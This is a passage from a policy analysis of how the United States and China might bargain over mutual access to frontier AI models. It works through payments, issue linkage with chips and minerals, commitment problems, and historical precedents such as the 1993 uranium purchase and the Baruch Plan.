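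China would receive no cash. Companies in every participating country would publish their training methods and give others access to their models, though the weights of the most advanced ones would stay closed. China's share of the world's AI computing power would also grow, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* sets out:

| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
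| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

Under Plan A, the American advantage over China would fall from ten to one to less than two to one. Alexander (2026), who helped write the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* why the group expects China to sign. Chinese leaders would share American worries about the technology and, because they were losing the race, "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the plan deliberately lets other countries catch up, because he thinks a monopoly on AI would be terrible. He thinks catching up follows naturally from slowing down and publishing research. China's gains are therefore partly a goal of the plan, and not only a way to get China to sign.

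In the comments on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong critique of Plan A, one of the plan's creators wrote that the party falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead. If China wants the deal more, it should need less compensation, yet under Plan A it gains far more ground than the United States. The United States mainly gets safety, along with protection against a few companies or officials gaining control of the technology, and it would have to value both very highly to accept the deal.

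In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the plan's central weakness is that the access and time to catch up that would attract China are what Washington would be least willing to give, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists similar doubts that either government would agree, and answers that anyone who holds them should look for an alternative.

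Plan A offers direct payments to third countries. China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could easily seize or destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes terms that would give the host countries money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and part of the wealth that AI creates. Alexander calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country could do much on its own with AI.

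Even generous payments may not persuade countries to host foreign data centres. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres however good the economics, especially if the United States had chosen Canada as an easy target. Mowshowitz does not think persuading them would be especially hard if the money were good.

The data centres are also how the plan would take back a payment in computing power. If the deal collapsed and both powers destroyed each other's data centres, only the chips kept in storage would remain, and the American advantage would return to about ten to one. Forethought doubts that either government would do this, since each would lose its own data centres too. China would in any case keep the published methods.

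### The uranium purchase

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from Russia, its former enemy, over 20 years, at an expected cost of about $12 billion. The uranium came from dismantled Soviet warheads. Russian plants diluted it until it was suitable only for power stations, and an American company bought it and sold it on as reactor fuel. By the last delivery, in December 2013, the programme had diluted enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads. For much of that time the fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity.

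Russia earned about $17 billion, or $850,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium. It was short of money in the 1990s and had more weapons uranium than it needed, so it valued the payment and lost little military strength by selling. The United States got fuel and a lower risk that someone would steal the material. The payment did little to restart an arms race, because it was money and the two states were already cutting their arsenals.

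The material also made the deal simpler. Both sides could weigh the uranium and measure how enriched it was, and the world market for reactor fuel gave them a starting point for the price. American inspectors could visit the Russian plants to check that the fuel came from weapons. Once Russia had diluted and shipped the uranium, it could not sell it again.

Small deliveries limited what either side could lose in a dispute. In the late 1990s the two countries disagreed over payment for the natural uranium contained in the fuel, and deliveries stopped for a time. Neither side had yet handed over most of what it had promised. The US government helped settle the dispute with $325 million, and shipments resumed.

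The knowledge evaluators gain from a model has few of these advantages. A buyer can't judge what it is worth before receiving it, and the seller can't show it without giving it away. The leader would keep its model and the knowledge after a test, but would lose the advantage of being the only one with that knowledge. Neither government could measure that loss, and no market sets a price for it. If a single test revealed that a new kind of attack was possible, the trailing state could then withhold its payment and keep what it had learned.

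Some parts of an AI deal are easier to count. The two states could set a price for each test, or a number of chips or hours of computing time to be given in return for each month of inspectors' access to a data centre. The closest equivalent to the uranium would be a promise to remove something physical, such as training chips that the trailing state agreed to dismantle in return for money. The leading state would then be paying for restraint, which would not help it price what leaks from its own models.

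### Whether payment rewards a rival

Many American officials and companies would object to paying China at all. Anthropic warned in its May 2026 policy paper that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. It wants to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to computing power and lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, whereas paying China in chips would expand that access. A Forethought author who is broadly sympathetic to Plan A worries that if the deal broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed, and might end up as a global dictatorship.

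Critics have raised this objection in the past even when payment was involved. Transformer criticised the administration's 2025 decision to let China have advanced chips for an expected $2 billion as a bad deal for American security. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser under President Biden, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended it on the grounds that AI progress had plateaued. The jumps in cyber capability that AISI has measured since then have weakened that argument.

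Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. If Washington paid Chinese firms to stop distilling American models, other firms might start distilling in hope of a similar offer. Buying uranium from existing warheads carried less of this risk, because making new weapons uranium to sell as reactor fuel would have cost more than the fuel was worth.

The usual reply is that a payment can help a rival and still leave the payer better off. In the table at the start of this section, the leader could hand over 0.02 and still gain 0.019, because the payment makes the race safer and protects its lead. This argument is strongest for inspection funding and safety tools, which do little to strengthen the trailing state's models. It is much weaker for chips that can train models and for recent models, because the harm to the leader may grow for years after the transfer.

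The strength of the reply also depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. Forethought's author thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking control much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance. He adds that for someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely anyway, the extra danger if the deal collapsed matters little. For someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects slow progress, the deal could make things much worse. American officials who hold the second view would see little benefit in a deal and would regard almost any payment to Beijing as a gift.

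## Linking access to chips, trade and other concessions

Two states that can't agree on a payment for model access can make agreement on access depend on agreement on another matter, such as tariffs or minerals. Political scientists call this issue linkage.

### Why two lopsided deals can make one acceptable package

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most of the well-known linkage proposals of the time seemed to come from states trying to extend their power in one area to others. They argued that linkage could also benefit both sides, for the same reason ordinary trade does. The first row of the table is the original worked example of model access. The second row uses invented figures for the trailing state's promise to keep supplying minerals that the leading state's industries need.

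| Issue | Leader's gain or loss | Trailer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | −0.006 | +0.034 |
| Secure mineral supplies | +0.020 | −0.005 |

The leader would refuse the first deal on its own, and the trailer would refuse the second, but if they sign both, the leader gains 0.014 and the trailer 0.029. The package works because the leader gains four times as much from the minerals as the trailer loses by supplying them, whereas a cash payment of 0.020 would have cost the trailer the full 0.020.

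A leader that cares about relative gains might still reject the package. If it subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own, the package has a slightly negative value for it, though it would accept if the minerals were worth 0.021 instead of 0.020.

Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can also ruin a negotiation. Suppose the trailer asks for advanced chips instead of offering minerals, and the transfer would mean a gain of 0.03 for the trailer and a loss of 0.03 for the leader. Both issues now favour the trailer, and the leader's loss grows from 0.006 to 0.036. Even a leader that had been willing to allow access without compensation might walk away, and the negotiators would do better to drop the chips from the deal.

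Some evidence suggests that linkage helps states reach agreement. One statistical estimate is that offering trade terms raised the chance of success in military alliance talks between 1860 and 1945 by 36 percentage points. But those states were choosing allies, and rivals have more reason to worry about what the other side will do with its gains. Larger packages also take more work to negotiate, a drawback that Tollison and Willett, and also Sebenius, stressed, according to Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004).

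### Nixon, Kissinger and the Soviet trade agreement

Richard Nixon, who became US president in 1969, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, made linkage an explicit policy towards the Soviet Union. They hoped that offering arms talks and trade would bring Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and Soviet restraint elsewhere. The arms talks began in November 1969 without much Soviet help over Vietnam. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, and Soviet leaders still received him in Moscow for a summit two weeks later. At the summit, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles.

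A trade deal followed in October 1972. Washington agreed to charge Soviet goods the lower tariffs that most countries paid, and Moscow agreed to repay $722 million of its Second World War debts. But only Congress could lower the tariffs. That August the Soviet Union had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jews. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then proposed to deny lower tariffs and government credit to communist countries that restricted emigration.

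At first the pressure seemed to work. Moscow stopped enforcing the tax in 1973, and about 35,000 Jews left that year. Kissinger then negotiated quietly for more to be allowed out. In October 1974 Jackson told reporters that he expected at least 60,000 people a year to be allowed to leave, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested in a letter to Kissinger that Moscow had made no such promise. Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment in December and separately limited new credits to $300 million over four years. A week after President Gerald Ford signed the law in January 1975, Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 that year.

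The arms agreements survived the collapse of the trade agreement. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Nothing in its text depended on tariffs or emigration, and each side wanted it for its own sake. Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had settled the outline of another treaty in November 1974, and their negotiators kept working on it. The two countries signed it in 1979, but President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay ratification after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

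The trade agreement might have failed even without the emigration condition, because the limit on credits removed much of what Moscow had hoped to gain. But the case shows that a legislature can add a condition after the governments have made their bargain, and that a concession a government might make quietly becomes harder to make once someone announces it as a condition of the deal.

Linkage worked better for Nixon with Japan. He and Kissinger got Tokyo to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. This linkage relied on power, and it worked with an ally that depended on the United States for its defence. China doesn't depend on the United States for its defence, and it has considerable trade power of its own.

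### What each side wants in late 2026

China's most obvious demand is for chips. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. He added that Chinese firms had ordered few because they were developing their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. He had an interest in playing down the effect of American policy, but if he is right about the orders, more H200s would be worth little to Beijing in a bargain, and Washington would have to offer something better.

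Chinese firms could also rent advanced chips in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that it said would keep companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing controls (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

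The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027 and could then change the text, which gives Washington something to bargain with.

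The United States needs Chinese minerals. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for tighter chip controls, and it suspended the ban a year later as part of the trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research institute, who pointed out that China still prohibits exports for American military use. Chips and minerals are thus already linked, through threats rather than an agreement.

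The table lists the main concessions that the two governments could add to a deal on model access.

| Concession | Who would gain most | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips better than the H200 | China | Washington refuses to license them |
| Advanced chips rented abroad | China | The US licensing rule is in force |
| Gallium, germanium, antimony and rare earths | United States | China's ban on the first three is on hold until 27 January, and its newest rare-earth controls until 10 January |
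| An end to distillation | United States | Beijing calls the accusations groundless |
| Purchases of American farm goods | United States | In September Bessent said China was buying enough soybeans but too little of other products |
| Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods each way | Both | The two sides have a framework but no final cuts |
| A longer tariff truce | Both | The truce ends on 10 January, and Washington plans a new 20% tariff on China |

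Access to the leader's models mainly favours China, as do both concessions on chips. If the United States offered chips and access together, it would be making two concessions to China, so China would have to add one that favours the United States.

A Chinese promise to end distillation seems a natural exchange for access, since both concern what Chinese developers learn from American models. The wording would be awkward, because Beijing would be promising to stop something it denies. The two governments could instead each promise to prevent unauthorised use of the other's models. But resellers hide where requests come from, so Washington would struggle to tell whether China was complying.

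### Official positions on trading chips for safety

American officials have kept chips out of the talks on AI safety. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left out chip export controls when he proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September. After Shenzhen, he said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His reason was that the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. On that view, giving China better chips in return for safety measures could make the United States less safe.

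These statements amount to a refusal to trade chips for safety measures. The refusal may not be permanent, since the administration has bargained with chip controls before. In September Bessent told Fox News that the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). A week after the November rule, Trump helped to get Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive. Trump's remarks on AI rules are hard to reconcile. He told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran (2026) reported, but Fox News reported that he said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

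China's government objects to the controls themselves. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the November rule typical economic coercion and accused Washington of stretching national security to interfere in trade between China and other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it also asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry offered or ruled out safety measures in exchange for looser controls. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips.

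China may have a principled reason to keep the two apart. In a July speech, Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and that its development should not be a solo performance by one country. If China regards the controls as illegitimate, making concessions to have them lifted would concede that Washington had a right to impose them. Washington has a similar difficulty, since it presents the controls as a matter of security, which a government isn't supposed to trade for concessions.

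Keeping the subjects separate has worked so far. Washington issued the chip rule three days before the leaders met, and they still reached their understanding on military AI. That was a short test, and the understanding required little of either side. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, suggested the dispute could affect the first round of the AI dialogue.

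### When a trade quarrel ends the testing

If the two governments linked access to trade, a quarrel over tariffs could end the tests. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019) modelled this problem in *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*. In their model, two identical countries sign agreements on two issues. Each later learns privately whether each issue has turned out well or badly for it, and either may leave. A country can leave one agreement and keep the other if they are separate, but must leave both or neither if they are linked. Once a country leaves an agreement, neither country gets anything from it.

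Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country if it turns out well and −6 if it turns out badly, while model access is worth 3 or −1. Each deal independently has a 60% chance of turning out well for each country. With separate agreements, both countries keep the access deal only if it turns out well for both, which happens 36% of the time. If the deals are linked, access still continues 36% of the time, but the trade result decides whether it does. A country with a bad trade result leaves both deals, because it loses 6 on trade and can gain at most 3 from access. A country with a good trade result stays, even if access is going badly. In 23% of all cases, a bad trade result stops both countries from testing each other's models when both would have continued. The average value of the two deals to each country falls from 4.7 to 4.1.

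Linkage does better when the issues are similar in size. If each were worth 10 or −2, a good result on one would keep a country from leaving over a bad result on the other, and the linked deal would survive 71% of the time. Its average value would be 8.7, compared with 7.2 for separate deals. Long and colleagues also found that linkage works best when the two issues have similar chances of success.

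The model assumes that each deal is worth signing by itself, so it leaves out the main reason for linking access to anything, which is that the leader might otherwise refuse it. In that case, a linked deal that may collapse can still be better than none. But trade between the United States and China is a much bigger matter than any testing programme, and it is unstable. On 25 November Washington announced its plan for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and the next day China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond. If access depended on the tariff truce, evaluators would be preparing tests that might have to stop on 10 January.

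Negotiators could reduce this danger by signing the access and trade agreements on the same day but giving each its own rules for withdrawal, much as the ABM Treaty was separate from the Soviet trade agreement. The drawback is that linking the withdrawal rules also deters cheating. If China hid its best model from American evaluators, Washington could respond with tariffs under a linked deal, but under separate agreements it could do little except cut off access to its own models.

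### Who has to agree

A package deal needs more people's consent than a deal on a single issue. In Washington, the Treasury leads the talks with China while the Commerce Department issues chip rules. BIS, part of Commerce, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. The American law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University in Shanghai, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that power struggles between departments were partly driving American policy (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

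Congress could limit what a president can offer. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority over rented chips. If Congress wrote such controls into law and gave the president no power to waive them, he couldn't trade them away, and the negotiators would be in the same position as Nixon and Ford.

China's commerce ministry controls mineral exports, and under the October proposal it would also license exports of advanced models. This might make it easier for China to put together a package, though outsiders see little of how Chinese ministries disagree. AI companies in both countries would also have to cooperate. A package that needed four independent approvals, each 80% likely, would have only a 41% chance of getting them all.

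A package can also gain supporters that a narrow deal would lack. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that progress on it could build trust. He thought a farm deal would help Trump politically after Republican losses in the midterm elections, particularly in agricultural states. Members of Congress from those states might tolerate an exchange of model access if it came with large Chinese orders for their crops, but they would have little reason to defend it if the orders stopped.

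### Putting a price on security

Linkage could also weaken the reasons each government gives for its policies. The United States asks Singapore, Malaysia and other countries to accept licensing rules on the grounds that advanced chips in Chinese hands would endanger its security. If it then relaxed those rules in return for minerals or access to a Chinese model, those countries might ask why they should keep accepting them. Washington would also find it harder to answer Guo's charge that it stretches the idea of national security.

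If Beijing received chips for letting Americans test its models, it would have a reason to withhold other safety measures, such as reporting a serious accident through the incident channel, until Washington offered something in return. Washington might also withhold warnings that it would otherwise have given for free. In the military understanding, neither side publicly gave the other anything in exchange for keeping humans in charge of weapons.

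Linking concessions is less dangerous when both address the same threat, because neither government is trading its security for something unrelated. For example, the United States could let Chinese evaluators run defensive tests on a withheld cyber model, and China could require its developers to warn foreign software makers of flaws before publishing a model's weights, as Z.ai did for some organisations before it published GLM-5.3. But early warnings are probably worth less to the United States than a secure supply of gallium, so Washington might not accept them in exchange for access to its strongest models.

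## Access that cannot be taken back and a gap that moves

A government can withdraw the concessions it might trade for model access, but it cannot make a rival's evaluators forget what they have seen. It can stop a payment, revoke a chip licence or raise a tariff within days, and Washington put its November chip rule into force three days after releasing it. A trailing state that opened its training records, or let its rival find ways to hijack its models, could not undo that either. Whoever gives something irreversible first has to rely on the other side's good faith.

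Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one will have a reason to break it later, and the other can foresee that.

### A two-step exchange

In the original worked example, the leader loses 0.006 from access and the trailer gains 0.034. If the trailer gives the leader 0.020 in return, each ends up 0.014 better off. The table shows what happens when one side moves first and the other then breaks the deal.

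| Who moves first | Result if the other side breaks the deal | What the other side gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader opens its model, payment to follow | Leader −0.006, trailer +0.034 | 0.020 |
| Trailer pays, access to follow | Leader +0.020, trailer −0.020 | 0.006 |

The trailer is more tempted to break the deal. Once it has tested the model, it has everything it wanted, and refusing to pay saves it the full 0.020. A leader that takes the money and keeps its model closed gains only 0.006, because it also gives up the safer race that access would have brought. If breaking a promise harmed either state by 0.01, for example by damaging its reputation, the deal would hold when the trailer pays first but not when the leader opens its model first.

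A promised concession is also easier to believe when the giver loses little by providing it. In the linkage example, the mineral supplies were worth 0.020 to the leader, but the trailer lost only 0.005 by providing them. If the leader opened its model first in return for minerals, the trailer would therefore gain only 0.005 by cutting off the supply.

### Paying first, escrow and smaller steps

Having the trailer pay first protects the leader, but the trailer could then lose 0.020 and get nothing. An escrow can protect both. A third party holds the payment, releases it to the leader after the tests, and returns it to the trailer if the tests never happen. This prevents nonpayment, provided both states trust the third party, but it does not stop the trailer from misusing what it learned.

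Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a more ambitious escrow, in which the United States would deposit resources to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that a state could break its promise once it got the deposit back, and that a deposit large enough to deter a state that expects enormous gains from AI may be politically impossible. They suggest keeping AI chips in a country that the depositor doesn't control and that could seize them after a violation. The depositor could keep using the chips remotely, so no return date would be needed.

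A trailing state could make a similar deposit to back a promise not to train its models on the test answers. The leader would still need a way to find out if the trailer had broken the promise. The date for returning the deposit might be easier to set than in Patell and Guest's case, because many leaked techniques lose their value within months.

Smaller steps limit what either side can lose at once. Suppose the two states split the exchange into ten equal rounds, with the trailer paying 0.002 after each. If it refuses one payment, it saves 0.002 but loses 0.0014 from every later round, so it should pay as long as it expects at least two more. It has no reason to make the last payment, because no round follows. If the leader expects the trailer to skip that payment, it won't open its model for the last round, and then the trailer has no reason to make the payment before it. The same reasoning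 can repeat back to the first round, so that the exchange never starts. Leaving the number of rounds open avoids this as long as the trailer sees at least a 59% chance of another round each time.

But knowledge doesn't come in equal pieces. If the first round gave the trailer half of its total gain, each of the other nine would be worth slightly less than the 0.002 it had to pay, so the trailer would leave after the first. To avoid this, the two states could start with an old model, then move to one already on sale, and leave withheld models until last. The leader would then risk its most valuable knowledge only after the trailer had paid for several rounds of access it wanted less.

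### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States faced a harder version of this problem, because it alone had atomic bombs and was offering to give them up. Bernard Baruch presented the offer to a United Nations commission on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the states had agreed on punishments for violators. It would make most technical disclosures only after the treaty was in force.

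Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would come later.

Either order would have exposed the side that moved first. Under the American plan, the authority would first have surveyed and taken control of the world's uranium, opening Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet plan would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. A congressional study on GovInfo reports that Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, was concerned that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

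Baruch's plan drew on a March 1946 report by consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their chapter on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Other countries would need years to build plants and train skilled workers, and the existing American plants would stay where they were, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway.

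The United States could not take back knowledge once it had shared it, so the consultants proposed releasing it in stages. Negotiators would get enough theory to understand the proposals, the authority would get practical information as it took on each task, and weapons research could come last. The consultants thought the theory might shorten a rival's programme by about a year, or not at all. American military planners were less confident that anyone could separate safe from dangerous information. In a paper published by the State Department, they argued that knowledge of how to produce atomic energy for industry needed the same protection as knowledge of how to build the bomb.

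Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee overseeing the consultants, saw the first stage as a test of the other side's good faith. If a state cheated then, the process would stop. The consultants had not wanted stages, because they feared that a schedule built on distrust would put other countries off. The schedule also left those countries unsure when, or whether, the United States would give up its bombs.

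The talks faced obstacles besides the order of steps. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors stay permanently. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The case shows how a commitment problem arises, but it is weak evidence that a better schedule would have produced a treaty.

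The United States refused to move first and kept its monopoly for only about three more years after Baruch's speech, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The consultants had warned that the monopoly would fade in any case and that other countries might surpass the United States.

Their distinction between knowledge and facilities also applies to AI. Exchanging model access gives away knowledge but not the leader's chips or data centres. A test puts less of the American lead at risk if that lead rests mainly on computing power than if it rests on techniques a visitor could learn.

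### How long a leaked technique keeps its value

A bomb design still works decades after someone steals it. Most AI techniques are valuable to a rival only until it would have found them for itself. If the trailer is g months behind, and a technique is a months old when its evaluators learn it, the leak saves the trailer roughly

months saved = g − a − b

where b is the time it needs to build the technique into a model of its own. If the result is negative, the leak saves nothing. The table assumes that b is three months.

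| Gap | Evaluators test the model as soon as it is finished | Evaluators test it three months later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (AISI, lower figure) | 1 month saved | Nothing saved |
| 7 months (AISI, upper figure) | 4 months | 1 month |
| 12 months (US officials, upper figure) | 9 months | 6 months |
| 14 months (ChinaTalk, if Chinese firms could not follow American ones) | 11 months | 8 months |

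The last row may be the best guide to a model the leader has kept secret, since the trailing state's developers cannot distil its answers or read about its methods. The first two rows are more realistic for models already on sale. All these figures are probably upper limits, because a trailing state short of chips may learn a technique but be unable to use it at full scale.

The leader could therefore protect itself by delaying tests. With a seven-month gap, a three-month delay cuts the value of the leak from four months to one. But the delay would also mean that the trailer learns about a secret advance three months later. In the earlier example of two firms that agree to slow down, that would be worth six weeks of full-speed work to a cheating leader.

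A technique leaked through a single test would save the trailer up to four months, but the trailer would then fall back to seven months behind on the next technique. If the trailer's evaluators could test each of the leader's new models as soon as it was finished, the gap might shrink to about three months and stay there. So a leader could reasonably accept one exchange but refuse a permanent arrangement on the same terms.

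Some leaked knowledge stays useful much longer. A flaw in industrial software that operators rarely update can be exploited for years. Instructions for making a biological weapon remain just as dangerous after a better model comes out. Delaying a test protects the leader's commercial and military lead, but it does little to reduce these dangers.

Losing a few months could also matter more near the end of a race. If the leader were about to build a system that would give it a decisive advantage, a technique that saved the trailer four months might change who wins, and the race could end before the technique lost its value.

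### If the trailer takes the lead

Equal terms favour whichever state is behind. If China overtook the United States, American evaluators would want to see the strongest Chinese models, and Beijing would have the same reasons to refuse that Washington has now. An agreement signed today on equal terms would therefore give the United States some insurance in case it loses its lead. This argument is an inference from how the gains are divided, and no government has made it publicly.

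The worked example gives a rough value for the insurance. The state in front loses 0.006 from each exchange and the state behind gains 0.034. Over a long series of exchanges, the present leader would break even without any payment if it expected to be behind in 15% of them. With only two exchanges, one now and one several years later, it would need a 30% chance of being behind by the second. If it subtracted half of its rival's gain from its own, it would have to expect to be behind in about 38% of exchanges over a long series.

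Washington would probably put the chance of falling behind soon well below 30%, since the gap seems to have widened in the autumn of 2026. The chance over ten years is much harder to estimate. The leader might also fall behind in one area without losing its overall lead. For example, American developers could want to study a Chinese model that needed far less computing power, even if American models remained more capable.

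Mutual access insures the United States against losing its lead only if China stays in the agreement after overtaking it. China would then have strong reason to leave, and the United States could do little in response except close its own, now weaker, models. A long notice period would help. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either side to withdraw after six months' notice, and the United States gave notice in 2001. Six more months of testing would let the United States examine the models that had overtaken its own, and perhaps give it time to learn from them. The United States would have to accept the same delay if it wanted to leave first.

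Governments' intentions may change as well. Patell and Guest point out that a promise may lose credibility when new leaders take office or current ones become much more powerful. A three-year access agreement signed at the December summit would pass to a new American president in January 2029.

### Computing power and the length of an agreement

An agreement can also become harder to keep even if neither side's models change. In Gan's model of a pause, both states keep adding computers, and their computing power doubles every six months. A state that starts cheating after a year therefore has four times as much computing power as at the start and can catch up faster.

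In the model, a state that honours the pause gets a payoff of 2.5, before paying for inspections. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection, and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time needed to catch up shrinks, inspectors have less time to catch a cheat, so both states must pay for closer monitoring to keep the chance at 32%.

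| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Each state gains 1.5 from the pause, so the loss becomes too large just before month 19. This limit falls to about month 11 if either the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after detecting cheating or computing power doubles every three months.

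These dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs. When he replaces them with the risks from his own scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement works only between about months 6 and 10. Before month 6, the leader would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not believable. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In his main scenario, the leader would still finish first after restarting, so a trailer that cared only about who finishes first would have less reason to cheat.

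Gan doesn't model an exchange of model access, but access would probably affect such a pause in two ways. In his calibration, knowledge spreading from the leader accounts for 81% of the trailer's initial progress, and halving the rate of spread lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. If tests leaked techniques, they would shorten the catch-up time and leave the leader less time to respond. But if tests made cheating easier to detect, they would lower the cost of monitoring and so prolong the pause.

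The tests would also have to become more frequent. A system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start, when catching up takes 12 months, but too slow for cheating that began a year later, when catching up takes 8.6. A long agreement with a fixed testing schedule would therefore get weaker each year, so the two states would do better to agree on progressively shorter intervals at the outset or review them regularly. Gan leaves renegotiation out of the model, though he notes that repeated renewals could make agreement easier.

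A smaller gap makes the exchange more equal but makes the pause harder to keep. For two states with equal models and computing power, Gan finds that the pause lasts about 12 months if a cheating state needs a 12-month lead to win. If a six-month lead is enough, the pause cannot start at his baseline monitoring cost.

### Who gains from leaving first

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider agreements enforced partly by the chips themselves. A security processor on each AI chip would prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. They then ask when a state would secretly break such an agreement. If keeping it is worth 1, breaking it first is worth

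U × (1 − P) × w

where U is the value of winning the race, P is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first cheat's chance of winning. The state stays in the agreement if the result is below 1. With U at 1.5 and P at 10%, it stays unless w is above 74%. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep w much closer to 50%, since the other side can respond before the cheat has built a large lead.

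The formula also implies that at U = 1.5, no head start is worth having once P exceeds one third. The paper gives the threshold as 1/U, which would be two thirds, but this does not follow from its own inequality.

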